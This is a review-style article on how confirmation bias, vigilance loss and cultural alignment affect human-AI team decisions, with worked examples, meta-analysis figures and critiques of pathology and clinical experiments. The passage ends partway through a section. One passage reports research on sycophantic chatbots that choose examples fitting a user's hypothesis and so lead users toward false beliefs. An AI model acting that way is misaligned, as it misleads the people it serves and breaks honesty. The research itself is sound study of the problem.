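# Confirmation bias, vigilance decrement and cultural alignment in human-AI team decisions

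## How a human-AI team reaches a decision and how its success is measured

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that contribute to the same decision or task. A radiologist and the image-recognition software that helps read scans form such a team, as do a pilot and an autopilot. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) places the AI's role on a range from a fixed tool, whose recommendations people accept or reject, to a partner that adjusts its suggestions to what people do. People usually build these teams hoping that humans and machines will make different mistakes, so that each can correct the other's.

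Three problems make that hope harder to realise. First, people favour advice that agrees with what they already believe (confirmation bias). Second, people monitoring a system that is nearly always right miss its rare errors, partly because they become worse at detecting errors the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement). Third, cultural alignment, the fit between an AI system's values, assumptions and manner and those of its users, may be poor, or so close that the system shares its users' blind spots.

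Researchers have mostly studied these obstacles separately. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experimental and field studies of human-AI teams in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*. They found that earlier reviews were fragmented and that many covered only a single factor, such as trust. Romeo and Conti's (2025) *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* comes closest to covering the obstacles together. This review of 35 studies is about excessive reliance on automated advice, but it also discusses confirmation bias as a contributor and cultural differences as a possible source of vulnerability.

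### Three ways to divide the work

In the first arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. Experimenters have studied this arrangement far more than any other. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the data that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) assembled for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Some designs ask the operator (the person who uses, checks or supervises the AI) for an answer before showing the advice, and others show the advice from the start.

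Alternatively, the AI acts, as an autopilot does, and the operator monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. The operator must notice rare failures that come without warning. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, a rate at which operators tend to dismiss the possibility of failure.

In the third arrangement, the operator reviews a finished piece of AI work. A recent example comes from research on human-AI teams. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search the literature, screen 15,495 records, select 420 papers and extract the numbers from them. The researchers then checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages, which they describe as a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability. This kind of review takes little effort, but a paper that the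 agents wrongly discarded at the start does not appear in the finished analysis, so a reviewer who reads only the result has no reason to notice its absence.

The arrangements differ in whether operators form their own answer. Operators who receive advice from the AI usually do, but those who monitor the AI or review its output may not. Without an answer of their own, they cannot disagree with the AI, even when it is badly wrong.

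Even an operator who forms a judgment does not provide an independent check on an AI system, according to *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies. People anchor on the AI's recommendation and then gather information for or against it, so the team loses the reliability it would gain from two independent judgments. The committee estimated that wrong AI advice increases human error by 30 to 60% compared with no advice. The experiments behind that range date from 1994 to 2001, so it may not apply to current systems.

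### Reliance and the ways it goes wrong

Reliance means acting on the AI's output. An operator relies appropriately by following the AI when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its output when it is right. A general change in trust reduces one of these failures but increases the other. For example, an operator who becomes more sceptical of everything the AI produces will reject more of its errors but also more of its correct answers. An operator can reduce both failures only by distinguishing the AI's correct answers from its errors.

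Automation bias is the use of an automated cue in place of one's own search for information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which the cue is a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, such as when a doctor prescribes a wrong dose because the software proposed it, and errors of omission, such as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the software did not warn about it.

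Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring the tendency, finds three elements common to most definitions: an operator monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some normative rate, and performs worse as a result. The normative rate is an important part of the definition. For example, someone who rarely checks a pocket calculator is not complacent, because calculators rarely err.

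Scholars disagree on whether automation bias and complacency are distinct, and Romeo and Conti treat the terms as interchangeable. There is a case for separating them, since an operator can look at every output and still accept each one without question. Complacency often occurs with the vigilance decrement, but it comes from trust in a reliable system, whereas the decrement comes with time on task.

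The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm and prefer their own judgment even after seeing evidence that the algorithm performs better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of collaboration frameworks, describes automation bias as often the more dangerous of the two. Which error is more dangerous depends on the setting, and some clinical data discussed below suggest the opposite.

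### A worked example: one hundred cases

Suppose an operator and an AI system each answer the same 100 yes/no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and a later test shows the correct answers. The AI is right in 85 cases, and the operator, working alone, is right in 75. Their answers overlap as follows.

| Who is right | Cases | What a comparison of answers shows |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 68 | Agreement |
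| Only the AI | 17 | Disagreement |
| Only the operator | 7 | Disagreement |
| Neither | 8 | Agreement |

An operator who always follows the AI scores 85, and one who always ignores it scores 75. Resolving all 24 disagreements correctly would give 68 + 17 + 7 = 92. The remaining 8 errors can't be corrected if the team keeps every answer on which the operator and the AI agree. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so no disagreement alerts the team to these errors.

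Complementarity means that the team decides better than either the human or the AI alone, so here it requires a score above 85. Let *a* be the number of the 17 cases in which the operator adopts the AI's correct answer, and *b* the number of the 7 in which the operator keeps their own correct answer. The team scores 68 + *a* + *b*. It beats the AI only if *b* > 17 − *a*, meaning that the operator catches more wrong AI answers than they reject correct ones. It beats the unaided operator if *a* > 7 − *b*. An operator who adopts 12 of the 17 and keeps 4 of the 7 brings the team to 84, which is nine points better than the operator alone and one point worse than the AI alone. Experiments typically find a similar mixed result.

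Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved the general version in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the team keeps every answer that the human and the AI agree on, it is more accurate than either partner alone exactly when both inequalities hold. When the AI is the more accurate partner, the first inequality is enough. The team's advantage depends on how it settles disagreements, and high accuracy in either partner does not guarantee it.

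The three obstacles affect different rows of the table. Confirmation bias loses the 17 cases in which only the AI is right. An operator who accepts advice only when it agrees with them ends with 75 correct decisions, the same as without the AI, but is more confident because the AI agreed in 76 cases. Eight of those 76 are false confirmations, in which the AI makes the same mistake as the operator and reinforces it. Inattention loses the 7 cases in which only the operator is right, because an operator who stops checking accepts every AI answer and ends with 85 correct decisions.

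An AI that shares the operator's assumptions may increase the number of cases that both get wrong, which was 8 in the example. If the two accuracies stay at 85 and 75 but four more of the errors coincide, both partners are right in 72 cases, only the AI in 13, only the operator in 3, and neither in 12. The best possible score drops from 92 to 88, while disagreements fall from 24 to 16, so the team appears to work more smoothly. The two accuracy figures alone would not reveal the change. (If the errors were statistically independent, both partners would be wrong in 15% of 25%, or fewer than 4 cases in 100, so even the original example assumes some common cause, such as blurred images.) *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly compared the accuracy of people and language models and paid less attention to how their errors are distributed relative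 to each other.

The table classifies decisions by outcome and does not show the reasons for them. An operator who rejects a correct answer may be showing confirmation bias or algorithm aversion, or may have had no way to tell that the answer was correct.

Campagner and colleagues sorted real data in the same way, using seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the datasets, the teams did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In one of these three, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions. Their final decisions were 80% accurate, compared with 77% for their first answers and 73% for the AI.

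In the four datasets where complementarity failed, the AI was the better partner, and most of the loss came from clinicians relying on it too little. Campagner and colleagues' counts show that when only the clinician had been right, clinicians kept their answer about 85 to 91% of the time. When only the AI had been right, they adopted its answer in just 16 to 41% of cases. These counts fit less well with the paper's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In all four datasets, the AI was simulated and clinicians answered first, which may have encouraged them to stand by their answers.

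One of the successful datasets, though small, also shows that a team can sometimes correct an error both partners made. Seven orthopaedic surgeons judged 12 spinal X-rays with an AI and reached 88% accuracy, while neither the surgeons nor the AI exceeded 79% alone. In 10 of the 14 judgments where the surgeon's first answer and the AI's were both wrong, the final answer was right. However, the surgeons also introduced errors by reversing 16 answers on which both had been right.

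### Whether teams beat their better member

A team's performance is compared either with that of the human alone (human augmentation) or with that of whichever partner does better alone (synergy, also called complementarity). Human augmentation is the easier standard to meet, and it is the sensible one where law or ethics rules out full automation. Counting correct answers can also mislead when some errors do more harm than others. If one of the operator's 7 catches prevents a death, a team that scores 84 may be preferable to an AI that scores 85.

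Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the human-AI teams did better than the human alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

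Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages hide a good deal. Teams showed a loss of 0.27 on tasks that required a choice among fixed options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating content. The gain rested on 34 effect sizes and did not differ reliably from zero, though it did differ from the loss on decisions. The relative strength of the partners mattered more than the type of task. Teams outperformed both partners when the human was better alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54).

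One set of experiments in the collection, by Cabrera and colleagues, illustrates the split with an AI that was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People who sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. People who classified pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The number of cases at stake does not explain the split. In the 100-case example, the team can gain 7 cases over the better score or lose 17, whether the AI or the operator is the stronger one. The difference is that an operator who always keeps their own answer misses 17 cases the AI would have got right when the AI is stronger, but only 7 when the operator is stronger.

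An automated update by Vaccaro and colleagues (October 2026), a preprint restricted to generative AI, suggests that teams still do worse than the better partner alone. This had been in some doubt because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, points out, the loss was no longer evident in their earlier meta-analysis when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. In the update, teams outperformed humans alone by 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes. The 171 effect sizes that allowed a comparison with the better partner gave −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 after outlying experiments were removed. The intervals of the two meta-analyses overlap, so this is no evidence that teams have got worse. The comparison rests on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone, and AI agents extracted the figures with the light human checking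 described above. Teams that split a task into parts for each partner did better than others, though this is a correlation across very different studies.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute what the 2024 result shows about human-AI teams in general. They reviewed the 74 papers behind it and found that the typical experiment was one session of about 30 trials with no practice. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were correct. Without that feedback, an operator is unlikely to discover which of the 24 disagreements to settle in the AI's favour.

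The reanalysis gives their objection some support. When the AI explained its advice but participants received no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31). When participants received both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but it came from 24 effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the 74 papers varied feedback, so some other difference between the studies could explain the pattern.

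## What confirmation bias is and when favouring agreement is reasonable

Confirmation bias is seeking, weighting or interpreting evidence in favour of an existing belief, beyond what the evidence supports. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and looks for signs of it is acting reasonably. She is biased only if she looks in the wrong places or becomes more confident than the signs warrant.

The bias can affect three parts of her reasoning. Biased search affects which evidence she collects, as when she orders tests that could support pneumonia and none that could point to a blood clot. Biased interpretation affects how she reads unclear evidence, as when she takes a faint shadow on an X-ray for infection because she expects one. Biased weighting affects how far clear evidence moves her. She may know that a normal blood test counts against pneumonia but blame the result on a laboratory error, which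 she wouldn't have suspected if the result had been abnormal. A remedy for one part may do nothing for another, since a wider search doesn't help someone who dismisses whatever it turns up. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018), a meta-analysis of political bias, makes a similar division between selective exposure to information and selective evaluation of it, and adds selective memory.

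Researchers have sometimes used the term more broadly. Nickerson's review *Confirmation Bias* (1998) covers research on the bias "in a variety of guises" and defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis. Under that definition, a person can show confirmation bias without making an error, and Nickerson discusses whether the bias might be useful.

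### Wason's number task

The classic demonstration of biased search is an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told each of 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the student wrote down as many other sets of three numbers as they liked, with a reason for choosing each set, and Wason said only whether it fitted. The student kept a written record of the results and announced a rule once highly confident. If the rule was wrong, Wason said so and the student carried on until they found the rule, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

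The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The starting example suggests something narrower, such as numbers that go up in twos. A student with that guess who tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 gets a yes both times. Every set that fits the guess also fits the true rule, so no such set can reveal the mistake. The student can discover it only by trying a set that breaks the guess and still gets a yes, such as 1, 4, 9.

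Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The six had tried eight sets on average, and more of those sets conflicted with their stated reasons than fitted them. The 22 who began with a wrong rule had tried fewer than four sets on average, and 15 of them had tried none that conflicted with their reasons.

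Being told that a rule was wrong did not always help. One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5 before announcing that each number was two more than the last. She then proposed that the middle number was the average of the other two, next that the gaps between the numbers were equal, and then that one adds the same number each time. These three are nearly the same rule in different words. After 17 minutes she tried 1, 4, 9 and found the answer.

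Wason considered more charitable explanations. Students might have announced a rule early to get the session over with, but they seemed keen and were surprised to be wrong. They might also have assumed, from familiar number puzzles, that only one rule could fit the example. That could explain many of the 13 who made a single mistake, since 10 of them got the rule right on their next try. Wason thought it could not explain the nine who announced more wrong rules, because they already knew that more than one rule was possible.

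### When testing the expected case is efficient

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, attributed behaviour like that of Wason's students to a positive test strategy, and argued that it need not come from a wish to be proved right. People using this strategy test a hypothesis by examining cases they expect to fit it, or cases already known to have the property in question. Outside Wason's task, this is often the quickest way to find out that the hypothesis is wrong.

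Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a disease, and a doctor's rule of thumb picks out 100 patients as likely to have it. Sixty of the patients it picks are ill, so the rule wrongly picks 40 patients and misses 40 ill patients among the other 900. If the doctor tests a patient the rule picks (a positive test), she has a 40% chance of finding an error, compared with about 4% (40 in 900) if she tests one of the others (a negative test).

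The same counting gives a general result. Let *p* be the share of cases with the property, and suppose the hypothesis picks out the same share. The hypothesis then wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out, but the first kind of error falls within the share *p* that it picks out and the second within the remaining 1 − *p*. A positive test is therefore (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to expose an error as a negative test. In the hospital example this is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Positive tests are more likely to expose an error whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property, and Klayman and Ha argue that most real hypotheses concern rare things, such as diseases.

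Positive testing misleads when the hypothesis is narrower than the truth. If the guess is "numbers that go up in twos" and the true rule is "increasing numbers", every positive test will fit the rule, so none can reveal the mistake. If the true rule were instead narrower than the guess, such as "consecutive even numbers", only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 could reveal it. People usually can't tell which situation they are in. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation": testing cases that one expects not to fit, and testing the cases most likely to prove one wrong. Only the second is sound general advice, and it often calls for a positive test.

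They also describe a variation on Wason's task by Tweney and colleagues. The experimenter sorted sets of numbers into two classes, DAX if they fit the original rule and MED if they didn't, where Wason had answered yes or no. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual but did far better at finding the rule, because they treated the classes as two hypotheses and ran positive tests on both.

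People can still search poorly by asking uninformative questions. In experiments by Snyder and Swann, people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert tended to choose questions such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Introverts and extroverts answer this similarly, so the answer is weak evidence. According to Klayman and Ha, the error is mistaking an uninformative question for an informative one. Later experimenters found that people choose reasonably informative questions when they have the option, though they still prefer questions where a "yes" would support the hypothesis.

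Negative tests can also be hard to carry out. A university admissions panel sees how the students it admits perform, but it would have to admit some of the applicants it would otherwise reject to learn whether it was wrong about them. Similarly, an operator who reviews only the cases an AI system flags will find its false alarms but not its misses.

### How people weigh evidence for and against

The best-known study of biased weighting is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers gave 48 undergraduates, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure and gives the original figures. The students first read only a study's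 result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about its methods and criticisms of them, judged its quality and rated the change in their views again.

Each side thought the study it agreed with was better conducted. Supporters rated the conduct of the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points above that of the other study, and opponents rated it 1.8 points below. When the students had read only the results, however, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. The pro-deterrence result moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points towards capital punishment, and the other result moved them 0.7 and 0.9 points away from it. After reading the details and criticisms, supporters reported moving towards capital punishment after each study, and opponents reported moving away from it after each. Overall, supporters reported moving 1.5 points in favour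 and opponents 1.7 points against. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence can drive opposing sides further apart.

The uneven ratings have been replicated more consistently than that conclusion. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found them again across four studies, and so did Guess and Coppock, who repeated the original procedure online with 118 people. Lord and colleagues had asked students to report how their own opinions had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead measured opinions before and after has found the two sides moving apart. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) make the weaker claim that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

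The original experiment also had no control group, since every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how many studies on each side people read, and found that both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction of the evidence. Even among people with extreme views, each study against deterrence lowered belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Each study in favour raised it by an estimated 0.15 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People can rate a study as poor and still learn from it, so a low rating alone is weak evidence of biased weighting.

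### Anchoring, motivated reasoning and automation bias

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value on a later judgment. A nurse with no opinion about a patient's risk of falling might see a score of 70% and estimate 65%, when she would have said 40% without the score. This is anchoring and not confirmation bias, because she had no belief to confirm. But one can lead to the other. The National Academies committee cited above calls the result of anchoring on AI advice "akin to confirmation bias", because the AI's recommendation becomes the belief that people then check.

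In motivated reasoning, people favour a conclusion because they want it to be true. If a patient is convinced that a lump is cancer but desperately hopes it is not, confirmation bias would lead him to give too much weight to signs of cancer, while motivated reasoning would lead him to give too much weight to signs that he is well. Wason's students had no obvious stake in numbers going up in twos, so their errors are hard to attribute to wishful thinking. The death-penalty experiment can't separate confirmation bias from motivated reasoning, because people who support capital punishment presumably also want it to work.

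Confirmation bias and automation bias lead to opposite behaviour when a person and an AI disagree. If a pharmacist believes a dose is safe and the software flags it as dangerous, confirmation bias leads her to dismiss the warning, while automation bias leads her to accept it without checking. If the software also rates the dose as safe, both biases lead her to accept its answer. An experimenter who looks only at cases of agreement therefore can't tell the two biases apart.

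### What an adviser's agreement is worth

Trusting an adviser more when it agrees can be correct. In the example of 100 yes/no questions, the AI was right in 85% of cases overall. It was right in 68 of the 76 cases where it agreed with the operator (89%), and in 17 of the 24 where they disagreed (71%). The operator is therefore justified in trusting the AI more than usual when it agrees and less than usual when it disagrees.

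The mistake is to reject the AI's answer because one trusts it less. The operator was right in only 7 of the 24 disagreements (29%), so an operator with no other information about a case should switch to the AI's answer, even with good reason to trust it less than before.

Other information can change this. Suppose an operator who is right in 75% of cases overall has good reason to be 95% sure about one of them, and an AI that is 85% accurate on such cases disagrees. If their errors are independent, the chance that the operator is right falls to 77%, still well above half. More generally, when errors are independent, an operator should keep their answer to a yes/no question if their justified confidence in it is higher than the AI's accuracy on cases of that kind.

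The more often the AI agrees when the operator is right, compared with when the operator is wrong, the more its agreement should raise confidence in the operator's answer. In the example, the operator is right in 75 cases and wrong in 25, so the odds of being right start at 3 to 1. The AI agrees in 68 of the 75 cases where the operator is right (91%) and in 8 of the 25 where the operator is wrong (32%). Agreement is therefore about 2.8 times as likely when the operator is right, which raises the odds to 8.5 to 1, a probability of 89%. The table repeats the calculation for other advisers, keeping the operator's accuracy at 75%. The first three advisers are 85% accurate.

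| Adviser | Agrees when the operator is right | Agrees when the operator is wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the operator's | 85% | 15% | 94% |
| The original example | 91% | 32% | 89% |
| Four more shared errors | 96% | 48% | 86% |
| Agrees with everything | 100% | 100% | 75% |

An operator who assumes that the AI's errors are independent of their own would expect about 4 mistakes among the 76 agreed answers, but there are 8. The operator is overconfident because of a mistaken belief about the AI, not because they favoured any evidence unfairly. When the AI shares four more of the operator's errors, agreement becomes more common but is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. An adviser that agrees with everything may be reassuring, but its agreement provides no evidence.

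In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analysed what happens when a person consults such an adviser repeatedly. They modelled the person as an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. This reasoner tells a chatbot their current hypothesis, and the chatbot supplies examples chosen to fit it. If the reasoner takes these for a fair sample of the world, each example makes them more confident in a hypothesis that may be false. Averaged over many such reasoners, beliefs end up no closer to the truth than they began. Batista and Griffiths stress that this does not require confirmation bias on the person's part. They then tested the prediction with real chatbots and a modified version of Wason's task.

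### What an experiment must show

Following agreeing advice more often than disagreeing advice does not by itself show bias. An experimenter must also establish how far each kind of advice should have moved people, then show that agreement moved them further than it should have or that disagreement moved them less.

This requires recording each person's answer and confidence before they see the advice. The experimenter also needs to know how often the advice is right when it agrees with the person and when it disagrees, and participants need some way to learn those figures, such as feedback after each case. In the 100-case example, an operator with no special knowledge of a case should go from 75% confidence to 89% after agreement and to 29% after disagreement. Going to 97% and 65% instead would be evidence of bias. An experimenter can simplify the comparison by selecting cases so that the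 AI is right equally often, say 80% of the time, whether it agrees or not. Participants who have had enough feedback to learn this have no good reason to trust the AI more when it agrees.

Confidence also helps distinguish confirmation bias from a general distrust of machines. An operator who accepts the AI's answer only when it matches their own gives the same answers as one who ignores the AI, but only the first becomes more confident when the AI agrees.

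Biased search and biased interpretation need separate tests. To show biased search, the experimenter has to show that people passed over a check that was more likely to expose an error and took no more effort, since a preference for positive tests may be efficient. To test for biased interpretation, the experimenter can randomly assign people different expectations, tell them that these carry no information, and see whether they interpret the same unclear image differently. If participants believe that the expectation comes from a good source, such as an accurate AI, they are right to let it influence their interpretation, and the experimenter again has to work out how much influence is justified.

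## Confirmation bias when people work with AI

People may give too much weight to AI advice that matches their own view. The AI may also produce that match by agreeing with whatever they say or choosing examples that fit their view, which can mislead even someone who weighs evidence fairly.

Health Education England's guidance for clinical staff, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM*, distinguishes confirmation bias from rejection bias. Clinicians show confirmation bias if they accept AI output uncritically because it agrees with their intuition, and rejection bias if they dismiss it without due consideration because it doesn't. A clinician can have one bias without the other. Experimenters usually measure only the difference between how people treat advice that agrees with their own view and advice that doesn't, and either bias increases that difference.

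### Pathologists' estimates with and without AI

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in images of stained tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a molecular test. If the estimate is too high, the test may wrongly come back negative. Pathologists make the estimate by eye, usually without formal training in it, and often disagree with one another.

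Each participant judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen, along with coloured dots marking the cells it had detected. The AI was a real image-recognition model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown and blurred after three-quarters of the time. Participants could still answer after that. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every estimate.

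Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation, meaning mistakes that the person and the AI share. They counted a final estimate as wrong if it was more than 5 percentage points from the correct figure. Of the 560 final estimates that participants made with the AI, 357 were wrong.

Their first analysis covered 216 of these wrong estimates, in which the participant's original estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. For every extra point between the AI's estimate and the original one, the final estimate was on average another 0.61 points away from the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues interpreted this to mean that people follow AI advice more closely when it is near their own view.

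In a second analysis, the researchers calculated how much weight the original estimate and the AI's estimate each had in the final estimate. They counted the AI's advice as agreeing with the original estimate if the two were within 15 points of each other.

| | Agreeing advice (78 estimates) | Disagreeing advice (139 estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the participant's original estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
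| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Participants seemed to rely on the AI when it agreed with them and on their own judgment when it didn't. For all 78 estimates in the middle column, the original, AI and final estimates were each more than 5 points off in the same direction. These false confirmations made up 22% of the wrong estimates.

Rosbach and colleagues had expected the countdown to make the bias worse. Ask and Granhag had found that criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure, although Salman and colleagues had found no significant effect among software testers. In the pathology experiment, the slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. Reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means keeping one's original estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried pathologists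 accept the AI's estimate whether or not it agrees with their own, so that automation bias overshadows confirmation bias.

### What the slope and the weights can show

The slope of 0.61 measures how little people rely on the AI overall, so it is not evidence of confirmation bias. A pathologist who always moves 39% of the way from her own estimate to the AI's would end 6.1 points from the AI if they started 10 points apart, and 24.4 points from it if they started 40 points apart. Her slope would be 0.61, even though she gives the AI the same weight in both cases. It would be 1 if she ignored the AI and 0 if she copied it. Rosbach and colleagues recognise that a fixed weight could produce their result, and they ran the second analysis for that reason. In an appendix, they report a slope of 0.52 for the 203 final estimates that were correct, so the pattern is not limited to errors.

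There is also a problem with the sign. If *w* is the weight on the AI, then

final − AI = −(1 − *w*) × (AI − original).

With the paper's definitions of the two differences, a fixed weight should give a slope of −0.61. A slope of +0.61 would mean participants overshot the advice. For example, someone who first said 40% and saw the AI's 50% would end at about 56%. Such overshooting is implausible and doesn't fit the weights in the table, so Rosbach and colleagues probably reversed one of the differences when they fitted the model.

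With the sign corrected, the drop in the slope from 0.65 to 0.56 means that the weight on the AI rose from 35% to 44% under time pressure. This is the same increase in reliance that Rosbach and colleagues had already found with their other measure, so it is not separate evidence that the countdown weakened confirmation bias. The drop may also be due to chance, since it is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the two slopes are treated as independent.

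The second analysis is a better test, because someone who used a fixed weight would have the same weights in both columns. However, the weight of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, because it is hard to tell whether the AI's estimate or the original influenced the final answer when the two are close together. Rosbach and colleagues report no test of the difference between 0.60 and 0.43. A rough calculation gives that difference a standard error of 0.18, slightly more than the difference of 0.17.

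Analyzing only wrong final estimates could also make pathologists appear to give less weight to advice that disagreed with them, even if they treated all advice alike. Suppose the correct figure is 40% and a pathologist first says 60%. If the AI says 40% and she adopts its answer, her estimate is correct and drops out of the analysis. If she ignores the AI or moves only halfway, her estimate stays in. The analysis leaves out many of the people who followed disagreeing advice when it was good. Now suppose the AI says 55%, which counts as agreeing. Any answer between 55% and 60% is wrong, so her estimate stays in whether she follows the AI or not. Including the correct final estimates would remove this problem.

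The two-week gap is a further difficulty because people who judge the same image twice often give different answers, and no control group repeated the task without the AI. Some of the movement that Rosbach and colleagues attribute to the AI may be ordinary inconsistency. This affects their reliance scale more when the AI's estimate is close to the person's first estimate. A chance movement of 5 points towards the AI covers half the distance if the two estimates are 10 points apart, but only a sixth if they are 30 points apart. Average reliance was 0.55 for agreeing advice and 0.49 for disagreeing advice, and inconsistency could explain a difference that small.

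The higher confidence after agreement is also hard to interpret. Agreement should make people more confident, and images that seem easy may lead to both agreement and confidence. In one version of the abstract for *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues wrote that AI "may fuel" confirmation bias, and in another they wrote "fuels". Their data support the cautious wording at most. The experiment is stronger evidence that experts and an AI often make the same mistake on a routine task.

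### Psychologists, teachers and cadets

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied mental health professionals and psychology students who used a mock AI system to help them assess written descriptions of patients. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept the system's recommendations when they matched their own initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

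Acceptance is a weak measure of confirmation bias, because a psychologist who ignores the AI will still "accept" a recommendation that matches her own diagnosis. The trust ratings are more informative, but it can be right to trust an adviser more after it agrees. The scepticism of self-described experts would be a mistake only if they overestimated their own accuracy or underestimated the AI's.

Rosbach and colleagues cite similar findings from other settings. Nazaretsky and colleagues found teachers reluctant to accept AI recommendations that contradicted what they believed about their students. Wysocki and colleagues found that clinicians deciding whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19 used the AI's explanations to justify their initial decisions, but did not abandon those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. This second finding is closer to biased weighting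 than to a simple preference for agreement, because the clinicians gave weight to explanations mainly when they supported the initial decision. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared two equally accurate AI systems and found that people agreed more with the one that made human-like errors. If this holds more widely, people may prefer AI systems that are less able to correct their mistakes.

People can also have good reason to be reluctant to change their minds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task three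 years earlier.

In the paper's main results, the cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%, but its summary tables give 14% and 23% without explaining the discrepancy. The cadets had better reason to keep their first answers, because they had been right in 77% of their practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. They also took the adviser's record into account, switching in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues designed the experiment to study automation bias, and these rates combine advice that agreed with the cadets and advice that didn't, so they are only indirect evidence about confirmation bias.

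### Physicians and false confirmation

Rosenbacke's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, focuses most on false confirmation. Eleven physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation of that diagnosis. They made 330 diagnoses in all and described their reasoning aloud.

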